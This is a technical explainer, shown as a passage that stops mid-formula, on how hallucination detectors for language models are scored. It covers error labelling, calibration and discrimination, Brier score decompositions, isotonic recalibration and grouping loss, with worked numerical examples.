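# Measuring hallucination detectors: calibration, discrimination and the errors they miss

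## What hallucination detectors measure and how they are scored

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some of that text is fluent and plausible but wrong, and is usually called a hallucination. A hallucination detector is a program that scores each of a model's answers by how likely it is to be wrong. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes a system that uses a threshold on the score to separate the safer answers, which it acts on, from the rest, which it sends to a human reviewer.

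A detector's score is easiest to understand as a forecast of error, so a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the answer is wrong. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, orients every score so that a higher number means a higher risk of error. Many other papers score the chance that the answer is correct, which can be converted by subtracting it from 1.

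### What counts as an error

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve the word for confident errors, which excludes replies such as "I don't know". Researchers also treat such replies inconsistently in test sets. Li and colleagues drop them before scoring, while *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) counts a refusal as a hallucination.

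There is a deeper disagreement about what makes an answer correct. An answer can be wrong because it is false about the world, or because the source it should rest on does not support it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, call these failures of factuality and source faithfulness, and point out that an answer can fail either standard while meeting the other.

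*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told to follow a document containing the sentence "The capital of France is Tokyo" and answers "Tokyo". The document supports this answer, but the answer is false. "Paris" would have been true but unsupported. If a detector compared answers with the document and passed "Tokyo", the same result would be scored as correct against labels for source support and as a missed error against labels for truth.

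The same thing happens in ordinary question sets with no planted falsehoods. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two standards out as rules over the separate claims in an answer:

- Under reference faithfulness, an answer is an error if the reference answer fails to support even one of its claims.
- Under factual correctness, it is an error only if some claim contradicts the reference, or if it contains a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is false.

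Both rules pass a bare correct answer, and both reject a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail attached. They part over a correct answer that adds a true detail which the short reference happens to omit. Chatty models write many of those. An annotator labelled 900 answers for factual correctness, and among the 300 that came from the model Mistral-7B found 153 wrong. GPT-5.4, acting as an automatic labeller with a prompt worded around faithfulness, marked 297 of the same 300 as wrong. With a prompt worded around factual correctness its count fell to 176. The base rate, meaning the share of answers in a test set that are wrong, was therefore 51% or 99% depending on who labelled and by what rule. (Not every labeller was this sensitive: Claude Opus 4.7, with the faithfulness prompt, stayed within four percentage points of the human count.)

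The way errors are labelled can change which detector scores higher. *The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on Mistral's answers to real Google search questions, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. The detectors included perplexity, a simple measure of the model's confidence, and semantic entropy, a measure of agreement between repeated answers. When answers with little word overlap with the reference were labelled wrong, perplexity reached 0.852 and semantic entropy 0.836. When a judge model labelled the answers, perplexity fell to 0.584 and semantic entropy only to 0.729. The judge's labels deserve more trust because they matched human labels far better on a sample of 200 answers, though that sample was chosen to include many cases where the two labelling methods disagreed. Belikova and Rykov reasonably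 conclude that a score describes a detector on a particular benchmark, not the detector alone.

### Source signals

Detectors use three kinds of evidence. One kind is source signals, which indicate where an answer came from and whether a cited or supplied source supports it.

The most common way to get a detector score is an entailment check. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must accept the claim, and a model trained for this task estimates the probability that it does. One minus that probability can serve as the score. Valjakka and colleagues ran such a model with the reference as the text and the answer as the claim, and marked the answer as wrong if the probability fell below 0.5. An entailment check cannot distinguish a false claim from one that the source omits, so it flagged 138 of Mistral's 147 correct answers.

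Long answers need to be checked in pieces, since a page may support only part of a paragraph. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) splits each response into atomic claims and has a judge model check each claim against the web pages that the agent cited or retrieved. The share of unsupported claims gives a single number for the whole response. Human annotators agreed with 93% of the judge model's decisions in a sample.

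*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and Huber, 2026) checks whether a cited link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether the page supports the claim. Only the last check resembles entailment. A detector that runs only the first two rewards an answer for having a working, relevant link, even if the page doesn't support the claim.

Other methods judge where an answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, train a small classifier on a model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its next token. The classifier returns the probability that the answer came from the model's memory rather than the supplied text. Afendulev and colleagues instead ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Psychologists call the human version of this ability reality monitoring,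 and Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, test whether models can tell words a user supplied from words they produced themselves. None of these judgements of origin is itself a probability of error. In the Tokyo case, the answer did come from the document but is still wrong, so a detector needs another rule, such as raising the score when an answer that should rest on a document came from memory.

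### Confidence signals

A confidence signal measures how sure the model is. The cheapest version uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens as it writes. For an answer $a$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, these multiply to

$$p(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}).$$

Longer answers have smaller products because they have more factors, so researchers usually take the $T$-th root, which is the geometric mean probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean. With four tokens at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.32, the mean is 0.75 and the perplexity is 1.33. Detection performance can depend heavily on which tokens are included. Alves and Vermeersch obtained an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged log-probabilities over the answer field alone, but 0.64 when they averaged over the model's entire output, which included formatting and a longer explanation.

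A probe bypasses the output probabilities. Alves and Vermeersch take the hidden state at the last token of the answer, standardise it to a vector $z$, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top z + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on answers already marked right or wrong. The result estimates the probability of a correct answer, so the detector score is $1 - \hat{p}$. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which many commercial providers do not give, and it needs labelled answers to learn from.

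A detector can also use the model's stated confidence. The user asks the model how sure it is, and "80% sure" becomes a detector score of 0.2. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a related method, P(True), which appends a question asking whether the answer is true and uses the probability of the affirmative token. Stated confidence tends to be coarse. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, it took only 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers, which leaves few thresholds to choose from.

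### Consistency signals

A consistency signal measures how much repeated answers to the same question agree. The detector runs the model several times, choosing tokens with some randomness. Li and colleagues draw five samples per question, and *The Illusion of Progress* draws ten. A crude score counts the words the answers share. SelfCheckGPT, one of the detectors in *OpenHalDet*, checks whether the extra samples support or contradict the main answer.

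Semantic entropy handles the problem that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. It groups the samples by meaning, typically with an entailment model, and then computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$ (some versions weight the samples by their token probabilities). If all ten samples agree, $H$ is 0. If seven mean Paris, two Lyon and one Marseille, $H$ is about 0.80. If all ten differ, it is 2.30. Every score costs several runs of the model, which makes these detectors much more expensive than ones that read a single answer.

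Entropy and perplexity can both exceed 1, so neither is a probability. Recalibration converts either score into a probability of error by replacing each raw value with the error frequency observed on held-out data for values in the same narrow range.

A separate model acting as judge can belong to any of these families, depending on its input. A judge that compares an answer with a document provides a source signal, and one that compares several samples provides a consistency signal. A judge given only the question and the answer provides a confidence signal, though the confidence may be that of a different model from the one that answered. Judges are also used to produce the labels. Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to decide which answers are wrong before any detector runs. If similar judges are used for both detection and labelling on the same test set, the mistakes they share will be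 scored as correct.

### Calibration, discrimination and three ways to score them

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often answers are wrong, so that 30% of the answers with a score of 0.3 are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, stress that calibration is a property of a population of answers, so a well-calibrated score may not show which individual answers are right. Discrimination is how well scores separate wrong answers from right ones.

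The formulas need two numbers per answer: the detector score $s_i$, and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the detector's score and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Lower values are better. A detector score of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is wrong and 0.81 if it is right. Both calibration and discrimination affect the Brier score.

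AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one. With $n_1$ wrong answers and $n_0$ right ones,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one wrong and one right answer at random, bet that the score ranks them correctly, and AUROC is how often you win. Chance gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score leaves AUROC where it was and can ruin calibration.

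Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ bins by score. For each bin $B_m$, let $\bar{s}_m$ be the average score and $\bar{y}_m$ the share of answers that are wrong. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_m - \bar{s}_m\right|.$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the risk a detector forecasts and the error rate observed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that its value depends on how researchers group the forecasts into bins, a choice that papers rarely justify.

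Converting a paper's "probability correct" into a probability of error does not change any of these measures, as long as the outcomes and bins are flipped too. Figures from papers that use opposite conventions therefore need no adjustment for this difference.

Now consider a test set of 100 answers, 60 of them wrong, and a detector that gives every answer 0.6. It is perfectly calibrated, and it is useless for picking out errors, because no threshold separates any answer from any other. Compare a detector that gives 0.35 to every wrong answer and 0.25 to every right one:

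| Detector | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.35 if wrong, 0.25 if right | 0.49 | 0.28 | 1 |

The constant detector has a better ECE and Brier score than the other detector. However, flagging every answer that the other detector scores above 0.3 catches all 60 errors with no false alarms. Recalibration would change that detector's scores of 0.35 to 1 and its scores of 0.25 to 0, but would leave the constant detector's score at 0.6.

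A detector that discriminates well can still have a Brier score no better than that of a constant forecast, which gives every answer the same probability. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, a constant forecast has an ECE of 0.00 and a Brier score of 0.16. Their probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than their other methods, with an AUROC of about 0.88, but it has an ECE of 0.22 and the same Brier score of 0.16.

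Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibrated scores. Alves and Vermeersch reply, in effect, that a developer can correct miscalibration afterwards, but rescaling the scores without changing their order does not improve discrimination. A single total combines the two properties, which is why weather forecasters split the Brier score into parts.

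*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies that split between calibration and discrimination to three signals whose ECEs, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. Agreement across answers had more than twice the discrimination component of stated confidence. But the split is an average over a test set, so it does not identify the errors a detector misses, such as a false answer that the model repeats in every sample or one that it copies accurately from a false document. When one detector beats another, the remaining questions are which component improved and which errors both still miss.

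## Theory: how a detector's score splits into parts

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) splits the Brier score of weather forecasts into uncertainty, reliability and resolution. Uncertainty measures how uncertain the events themselves are. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad despite the name, and resolution measures discrimination. The same algebra works for a hallucination detector if the event is "this answer is wrong" instead of "it will rain tomorrow".

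### Murphy's split from three Brier scores

Murphy's own derivation is long and partly geometric. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one, which compares three forecasts for the same set of answers:

- The issued forecast is the detector's own score, $s$.
- The recalibrated forecast, $q$, replaces each score with the share of wrong answers among all the answers that received that score.
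- The base-rate forecast gives every answer the same number, the base rate $\bar{y}$.

Each forecast has a Brier score, and the three are related by

$$\text{BS}(s) = \big[\text{BS}(s) - \text{BS}(q)\big] - \big[\text{BS}(\bar{y}) - \text{BS}(q)\big] + \text{BS}(\bar{y}).$$

This equation holds for any numbers, because everything on the right except $\text{BS}(s)$ cancels. The miscalibration component (MCB), $\text{BS}(s) - \text{BS}(q)$, is the improvement from recalibration. The discrimination component (DSC), $\text{BS}(\bar{y}) - \text{BS}(q)$, is the amount by which the recalibrated score beats a constant forecast. The uncertainty component (UNC) is $\text{BS}(\bar{y})$.

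It takes one more step to get from these differences to Murphy's formulas. Take all $n_k$ answers that received the score $s_k$, and let $\bar{y}_k$ be the share of them that are wrong. If we forecast some number $c$ for every answer in this group, the mean squared difference is

$$\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i}(c - y_i)^2 = (c - \bar{y}_k)^2 + \bar{y}_k(1-\bar{y}_k).$$

(Expand the square and use the fact that $y_i^2 = y_i$, since $y_i$ is 0 or 1.) The last term is the same whatever $c$ is. Changing the forecast from $s_k$ to $\bar{y}_k$ therefore saves exactly $(s_k - \bar{y}_k)^2$, and changing it from the base rate to $\bar{y}_k$ saves $(\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2$. Averaging over the $K$ different scores gives

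$$\text{MCB} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(s_k-\bar{y}_k)^2, \qquad \text{DSC} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2, \qquad \text{UNC} = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}),$$

$$\text{BS} = \text{MCB} - \text{DSC} + \text{UNC}.$$

The detector's scores $s_k$ appear only in the miscalibration component. Discrimination depends on how the detector sorts answers into groups, not on the scores it gives those groups. Discrimination can't exceed the uncertainty component, and equals it only if every group is entirely wrong or entirely right.

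*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that the same split exists for every proper score, meaning a score that a forecaster optimises in expectation by reporting the true probability. It also proves that a better-informed forecast has at least as much resolution. Forecast A is better informed than forecast B if someone who has A could imitate the statistical behaviour of B by adding randomness to A. For example, if B is A rounded to one decimal place, B can't have more resolution than A.

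### A worked example

Suppose a detector scores 100 answers, 30 of which are wrong, and uses only three scores.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Share wrong | Adds to miscalibration | Adds to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.0180 | 0.0180 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.0162 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.0212 | 0.0372 |

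For the score of 0.9, the miscalibration entry is $0.2 \times (0.9-0.6)^2 = 0.018$ and the discrimination entry is $0.2 \times (0.6-0.3)^2 = 0.018$. The uncertainty component is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so the Brier score is $0.0212 - 0.0372 + 0.21 = 0.194$.

Adding up the squared differences directly gives the same result. The 20 answers with a score of 0.9 contribute 12 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 = 6.6. The 30 answers with 0.5 contribute 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and the 50 answers with 0.1 contribute 6 × 0.81 + 44 × 0.01 = 5.3. The total is 19.4, or 0.194 per answer.

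Most of the miscalibration comes from the score of 0.9, which is too high because only 60% of the answers that receive it are wrong. Recalibration changes the three scores to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.12, and the Brier score falls to 0.1728. This more than doubles the detector's improvement over the constant forecast, from 0.016 to 0.0372.

Recalibration doesn't change AUROC, because it keeps the three groups in the same order. There are 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. Each pair gives one point if the wrong answer has the higher score and half a point if the scores tie. A wrong answer scored 0.9 scores higher than 62 right answers and ties with 8, so it gets 66 points. A wrong answer scored 0.5 gets 53 points, and one scored 0.1 gets 22. The total is 12 × 66 + 12 × 53 + 6 × 22 = 1,560, so AUROC is 1,560 / 2,100 = 0.743 both before and after recalibration.

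### What goes wrong with bins

Most detectors give almost every answer a different score, which makes Murphy's formulas uninformative. When each group contains one answer, its share of wrong answers is 0 or 1 and the "recalibrated" forecast is perfect. The discrimination component then equals the uncertainty component for any detector, even one that picks scores at random.

Researchers usually deal with this by sorting scores into bins and using the average score in each bin. But the three components then no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two more terms are needed:

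$$\text{BS} = \text{MCB} - \text{DSC} + \text{UNC} + \text{WBV} - \text{WBC}.$$

WBV is the average variance of the scores within a bin. WBC is twice the average covariance between scores and outcomes within a bin, so it is large when the higher scores in a bin belong to the riskier answers.

If we put the scores 0.1 and 0.5 from the worked example into one bin, that bin has 80 answers, an average score of 0.25 and 18 errors (22.5%). The binned miscalibration is 0.0185 and the binned discrimination is 0.0225, so the three-part sum is 0.206, although the Brier score is still 0.194. The within-bin variance (0.030) minus the covariance term (0.042) is −0.012, which accounts for the difference. The binned discrimination leaves out the detector's separation of answers with a 12% error rate from answers with a 40% error rate.

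Conventions differ on where the leftover 0.012 belongs. Stephenson and colleagues add it to discrimination, because recalibrating the scores one by one can't easily remove it. Siegert's score differences automatically include it in miscalibration.

| Calculation | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Sum with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate scores | 0.0212 | 0.0372 | 0.194 |
| Two bins, leftover ignored | 0.0185 | 0.0225 | 0.206 |
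| Two bins, leftover in discrimination | 0.0185 | 0.0345 | 0.194 |
| Two bins, leftover in miscalibration | 0.0065 | 0.0225 | 0.194 |

In this table, the miscalibration component ranges from 0.0065 to 0.0212 for the same detector on the same answers. Two papers can therefore report different values for it even if their detectors are identical.

The problem also occurs with real forecasts. Stephenson and colleagues split the Brier score of 0.19 for 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, and with few bins the sum of the three parts was up to 25% too high. The size of the miscalibration component also depends on the recalibration method. When Siegert split the score for forecasts of whether each of 27 European summers would be warmer than the last, the component was 0.022 with five bins and 0.010 with a logistic curve.

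### CORP: letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plot forecast probability against observed frequency for 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The plots look drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. They propose CORP, which recalibrates by isotonic regression, finding the curve that best fits the outcomes without ever going down. The only assumption is that a higher score shouldn't mean a lower risk.

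The algorithm that finds this curve is called pool-adjacent-violators. It sorts the answers by score and starts with each answer in a bin of its own, whose value is the outcome (1 if wrong, 0 if right). Whenever a bin has a higher value than the next one, it merges the two and gives the merged bin their average. It stops when the values never fall. Here it is on six answers:

| Score | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
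|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The answer scored 0.20 is wrong and the next one is right, so the values fall from 1 to 0 and the algorithm merges the two answers into a bin with value 1/2. The answer scored 0.50 has value 0, which is below 1/2, so it joins the bin and lowers the bin's value to 1/3. The values no longer fall anywhere, and the last row is the recalibrated forecast.

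The components are then the same differences as in Siegert's derivation. The Brier score is 0.187 for the original scores, 0.111 for the recalibrated ones and 0.25 for the base rate of one half. The miscalibration component is therefore 0.076 and the discrimination component is 0.139.

The outcomes determine the number and edges of the bins, so two researchers with the same data will get the same components, and the components will add up exactly. Neither component can be negative, because the original scores and a constant forecast at the base rate are both non-decreasing curves, and the best such curve can't do worse than either. In the 100-answer example, the error rates already rise with the score (12%, 40%, 60%), so CORP keeps the three groups and gives exactly Murphy's values.

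Siegert treats the recalibration method and the reference forecast as choices that researchers should justify. In one example, again with summer temperatures, changing the reference from the long-run distribution to a forecast based on the previous year's temperature nearly halved the resolution term. Dimitriadis and colleagues disagree and want everyone to use isotonic regression and the base rate, which makes papers easier to compare. But Siegert has a point about references. If anyone can see that a model gets more dates wrong than capitals, a detector that has learned only this deserves little credit, yet a single base rate gives it full credit.

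### Why the isotonic fit flatters small samples

CORP fits its curve to the same outcomes it then uses to score the curve, so some of the fit is luck. In the six-answer example, recalibration turned scores of 0.70 and 0.90 into a 100% probability of error based on only two answers.

An even smaller case shows how large this can get. Suppose a detector gives random scores to two answers, one wrong and one right. Half the time, the wrong answer gets the higher score, isotonic regression maps the pair to 1 and 0, and the discrimination component is 0.25, the maximum. The other half, the algorithm merges the two answers and the component is 0. The component therefore averages 0.125, even though the scores contain no information.

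Luck makes $\text{BS}(q)$ too low, which inflates miscalibration and discrimination by the same amount because both are differences from $\text{BS}(q)$. The Brier score itself is unaffected. Small test sets therefore make a detector look less calibrated than it is and make recalibration look more useful than it is.

*A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) gives an example from insurance pricing, using a different proper score. The true miscalibration was 1.2274, and one estimate from an isotonic fit on the test sample was 1.2591. A second formula, equivalent with unlimited data, gave 0.9934 because the isotonic curve was too crude and stayed too close to the original prices. The estimate can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the formula.

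Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, consider overfitting a particular problem when a forecast is already close to calibrated. They recalibrate with a straight line instead. A line has only two parameters, so it is less prone to overfitting, and it allows them to test whether two forecasts differ in either component. But a line can miss nonlinear miscalibration, such as when a detector is well calibrated in the middle of its range and overconfident at both ends.

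Such tests can find differences that the total score does not show. Dimitriadis and Puke compared inflation forecasts by professionals and consumers, and found that the two groups were about equally well calibrated but the professionals discriminated significantly better. The overall difference in score was typically not significant.

### Reading a plot of miscalibration against discrimination

A plot is easier to read than a table for comparing many detectors. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same main title, puts the miscalibration component on the horizontal axis and the discrimination component on the vertical axis. Each detector is one point.

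The base-rate forecast is at the origin because it has no miscalibration and no discrimination. Along the diagonal the two components are equal and cancel, so every point there has the same Brier score as the base-rate forecast. Points above the diagonal have better Brier scores than that forecast, and points below it have worse ones. Each line parallel to the diagonal joins detectors with equal Brier scores, and higher lines are better. Ideal recalibration moves a point straight left to the vertical axis, so the detector in the 100-answer example moves from (0.0212, 0.0372) to (0, 0.0372).

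The height of a point therefore shows how good a detector could become, and its distance from the vertical axis shows how far the detector falls short of that. The 2023 paper's example uses forecasts of solar flares by four institutions on 577 days. The last column gives the uncertainty component, 0.211, minus each discrimination component.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score if recalibrated |
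|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

The Korean forecast has a better Brier score than the Dublin forecast, whose main problem is miscalibration. After recalibration, the Dublin forecast would easily score better than the Korean one. The Dublin forecast is therefore the better choice for anyone able to recalibrate it, but the Korean forecast is better to use as it stands.

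A point can even lie below the diagonal and still be worth having. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast of rain at Niamey had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its discrimination component was 0.044, higher than the 0.032 of a forecast based on past climate that scored 0.234. (With 86 days of data, these discrimination figures are probably somewhat flattering.)

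Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*. They trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. This differs from predicting whether an answer is wrong, but the mathematics is the same. They trained one version on unanswerable questions with their passages and another with those passages deleted, then calibrated both on the same examples.

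For the model Qwen2.5-7B on the question set SQuAD 2.0, the probe trained with passages had a Brier score of 0.088 and the other probe had 0.106. The first probe had discrimination of 0.167 and miscalibration of 0.006, compared with 0.152 and 0.008 for the second. Almost all of the gap comes from discrimination, so more calibration data would do little to improve the weaker probe's score. On the plot, the stronger probe is above the weaker one and only slightly to its left.

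### Grouping loss

Murphy's split compares a detector with a constant forecast, not with the best possible forecast from the same evidence. Two answers can receive the same score but have very different chances of being wrong, and the miscalibration component will not show the difference as long as those chances average to that score.

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, study the resulting loss, called grouping loss, and introduce a way to estimate it for ordinary classifiers. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, place it in a split that works for any proper score. Their split uses three quantities for each answer:

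- $S$ is the detector's score.
- $C$ is the true probability of error given only that score.
- $Q$ is the true probability of error given everything the detector had as input.

For the Brier score, with $Y$ as the outcome and $\mathbb{E}$ as the average over all answers,

$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

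Their example has two equally large groups. The chance of the event (here, a wrong answer) is 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. A detector that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, since half of all answers are wrong. The grouping loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5-0.1)^2 = 0.16$. The irreducible part is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and the two add up to the Brier score of 0.25.

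Miscalibration is the same in both splits, so grouping loss plus irreducible uncertainty must equal Murphy's uncertainty minus discrimination. Grouping loss is the discrimination that a detector could have achieved from its inputs but didn't. In the two-group example, discrimination is 0. A detector that scored the groups 0.9 and 0.1 would have a discrimination component of 0.16 and no grouping loss.

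The 100-answer example could also contain grouping loss. Suppose that of the 20 answers scored 0.9, 10 are about people and all wrong, while 10 are about places and only 2 are wrong. If those shares are the true error probabilities, the grouping loss within this one score is $0.2 \times 0.4^2 = 0.032$, almost as large as the detector's entire discrimination component of 0.0372. Changing the score from 0.9 to 0.6 would match the average error rate of the 20 answers, but it would still be too low for every answer about people and too high for every answer about places.

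The size of the irreducible term depends on the detector's input. A detector that reads only the question and the answer may be unable to do better than 50% on an obscure date. With access to a reliable encyclopedia, most of that uncertainty disappears. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado make this dependence explicit by adding another layer of unobserved information, which splits the irreducible term again.

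Measuring grouping loss is harder than measuring miscalibration because $Q$ is unknown. The estimator of Perez-Lebel and colleagues takes answers with similar scores, divides them into subgroups and measures how much the error rate varies between subgroups. The result is a lower bound on the grouping loss, since a better division could reveal more variation.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied it to older language models. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored the answers with SelfCheckGPT, the consistency detector introduced earlier. Across all the answers, the scores closely matched the error rates. But when they divided the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

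The average figures look much less alarming. On birth dates, the estimated grouping loss was 0.0021, about a sixth of the calibration loss of 0.0134. This is probably partly because small groups count for little in an average over everyone, and partly because the estimate is only a lower bound. Grouping loss also depended on the signal used. On questions about who composed a song, it was about ten times as high for the model's stated confidence as for SelfCheckGPT (0.0955 against 0.0095).

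### Why recalibration removes only miscalibration

A recalibration rule converts a detector's score into a new one without using the question, the answer or the source. If the detector gives two answers a score of 0.9, both get the same new score, so recalibration can't separate answers that the detector scored equally.

The best it can do is choose a good number for each old score. For the Brier score, the best number is the error rate among answers with that score, by the same argument that gave Murphy's formulas. Once the rule has made that choice, miscalibration is zero and there is nothing left for it to adjust. The formula makes the same point. For any rule $g$,

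$$\mathbb{E}[(g(S)-Y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(g(S)-C)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2] + \mathbb{E}[Q(1-Q)],$$

and $g$ appears only in the first term on the right.

However, recalibration can reduce a detector's discrimination if the rule maps two scores with different error rates to the same number, which merges their groups. A rule that reverses the order of some scores can also ruin the ranking. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado therefore recommend rules that never map a higher score to a lower number, and prove that these leave AUROC unchanged except where they create ties.

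Ties can raise or lower AUROC. In the six-answer example, pooling raised AUROC from 7/9 to 8/9 because it turned two wrongly ranked pairs into ties. Here again, the curve was fitted to the same outcomes used to evaluate it.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked the theory on artificial data, where they knew the true probabilities. Recalibration brought miscalibration close to zero but left grouping loss essentially unchanged. Giving the model a second input reduced grouping loss substantially, and rounding the model's scores increased it.

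Their test on real data, a set of German credit records, gave mixed results. They fitted the recalibration on one part of the data and tested it on another. Recalibration improved a logistic regression's Brier score from 0.19 to 0.18. It left a random forest's Brier score at 0.17 but worsened its logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, from 0.52 to 0.63. The theorem concerns the best possible recalibration rule, but a rule learned from limited data can be worse than none, particularly if the original scores were already good.

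A detector needs to use more information to reduce grouping loss. Chen and colleagues recalibrated separately for subgroups of questions, which improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the subgroup provides information that the score lacks. Adding another signal can also help, but averaging two calibrated scores can produce a miscalibrated one.

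The same limit applies to source checks. If a detector gives the same low score to every answer with a genuine, relevant citation, recalibration can raise that score to match the group's real error rate. But the answers that misreport their source will still have the same score as the accurate ones.

### The Yates covariance split

There are other ways to divide a Brier score. In 1982 J. Frank Yates proposed one that needs no bins and no recalibration:

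$$\text{BS} = \text{Var}(s) + \text{Var}(y) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s,y) + (\bar{s}-\bar{y})^2.$$

In the 100-answer example, the variance of the scores is 0.0976, the variance of the outcomes is 0.21 and their covariance is 0.06. The average score is 0.38 against a base rate of 0.30, so the last term is 0.0064. The sum is again 0.194.

The split is easy to compute, and its last term isolates a common fault: scores that are too high or too low on average. However, the split doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. Recalibrating the detector in the example lowers the covariance from 0.06 to 0.0372, although the detector distinguishes wrong answers from right ones exactly as well as before. The covariance was higher only because the scores were more spread out.

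The variance term is also awkward to interpret. A low variance reduces the Brier score if everything else stays the same, but a detector with no variance gives every answer the same score. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, regroups the terms into three that can never be negative:

$$\text{BS} = (\sigma_s-\sigma_y)^2 + 2\big(\sigma_s\sigma_y - \text{Cov}(s,y)\big) + (\bar{s}-\bar{y})^2,$$

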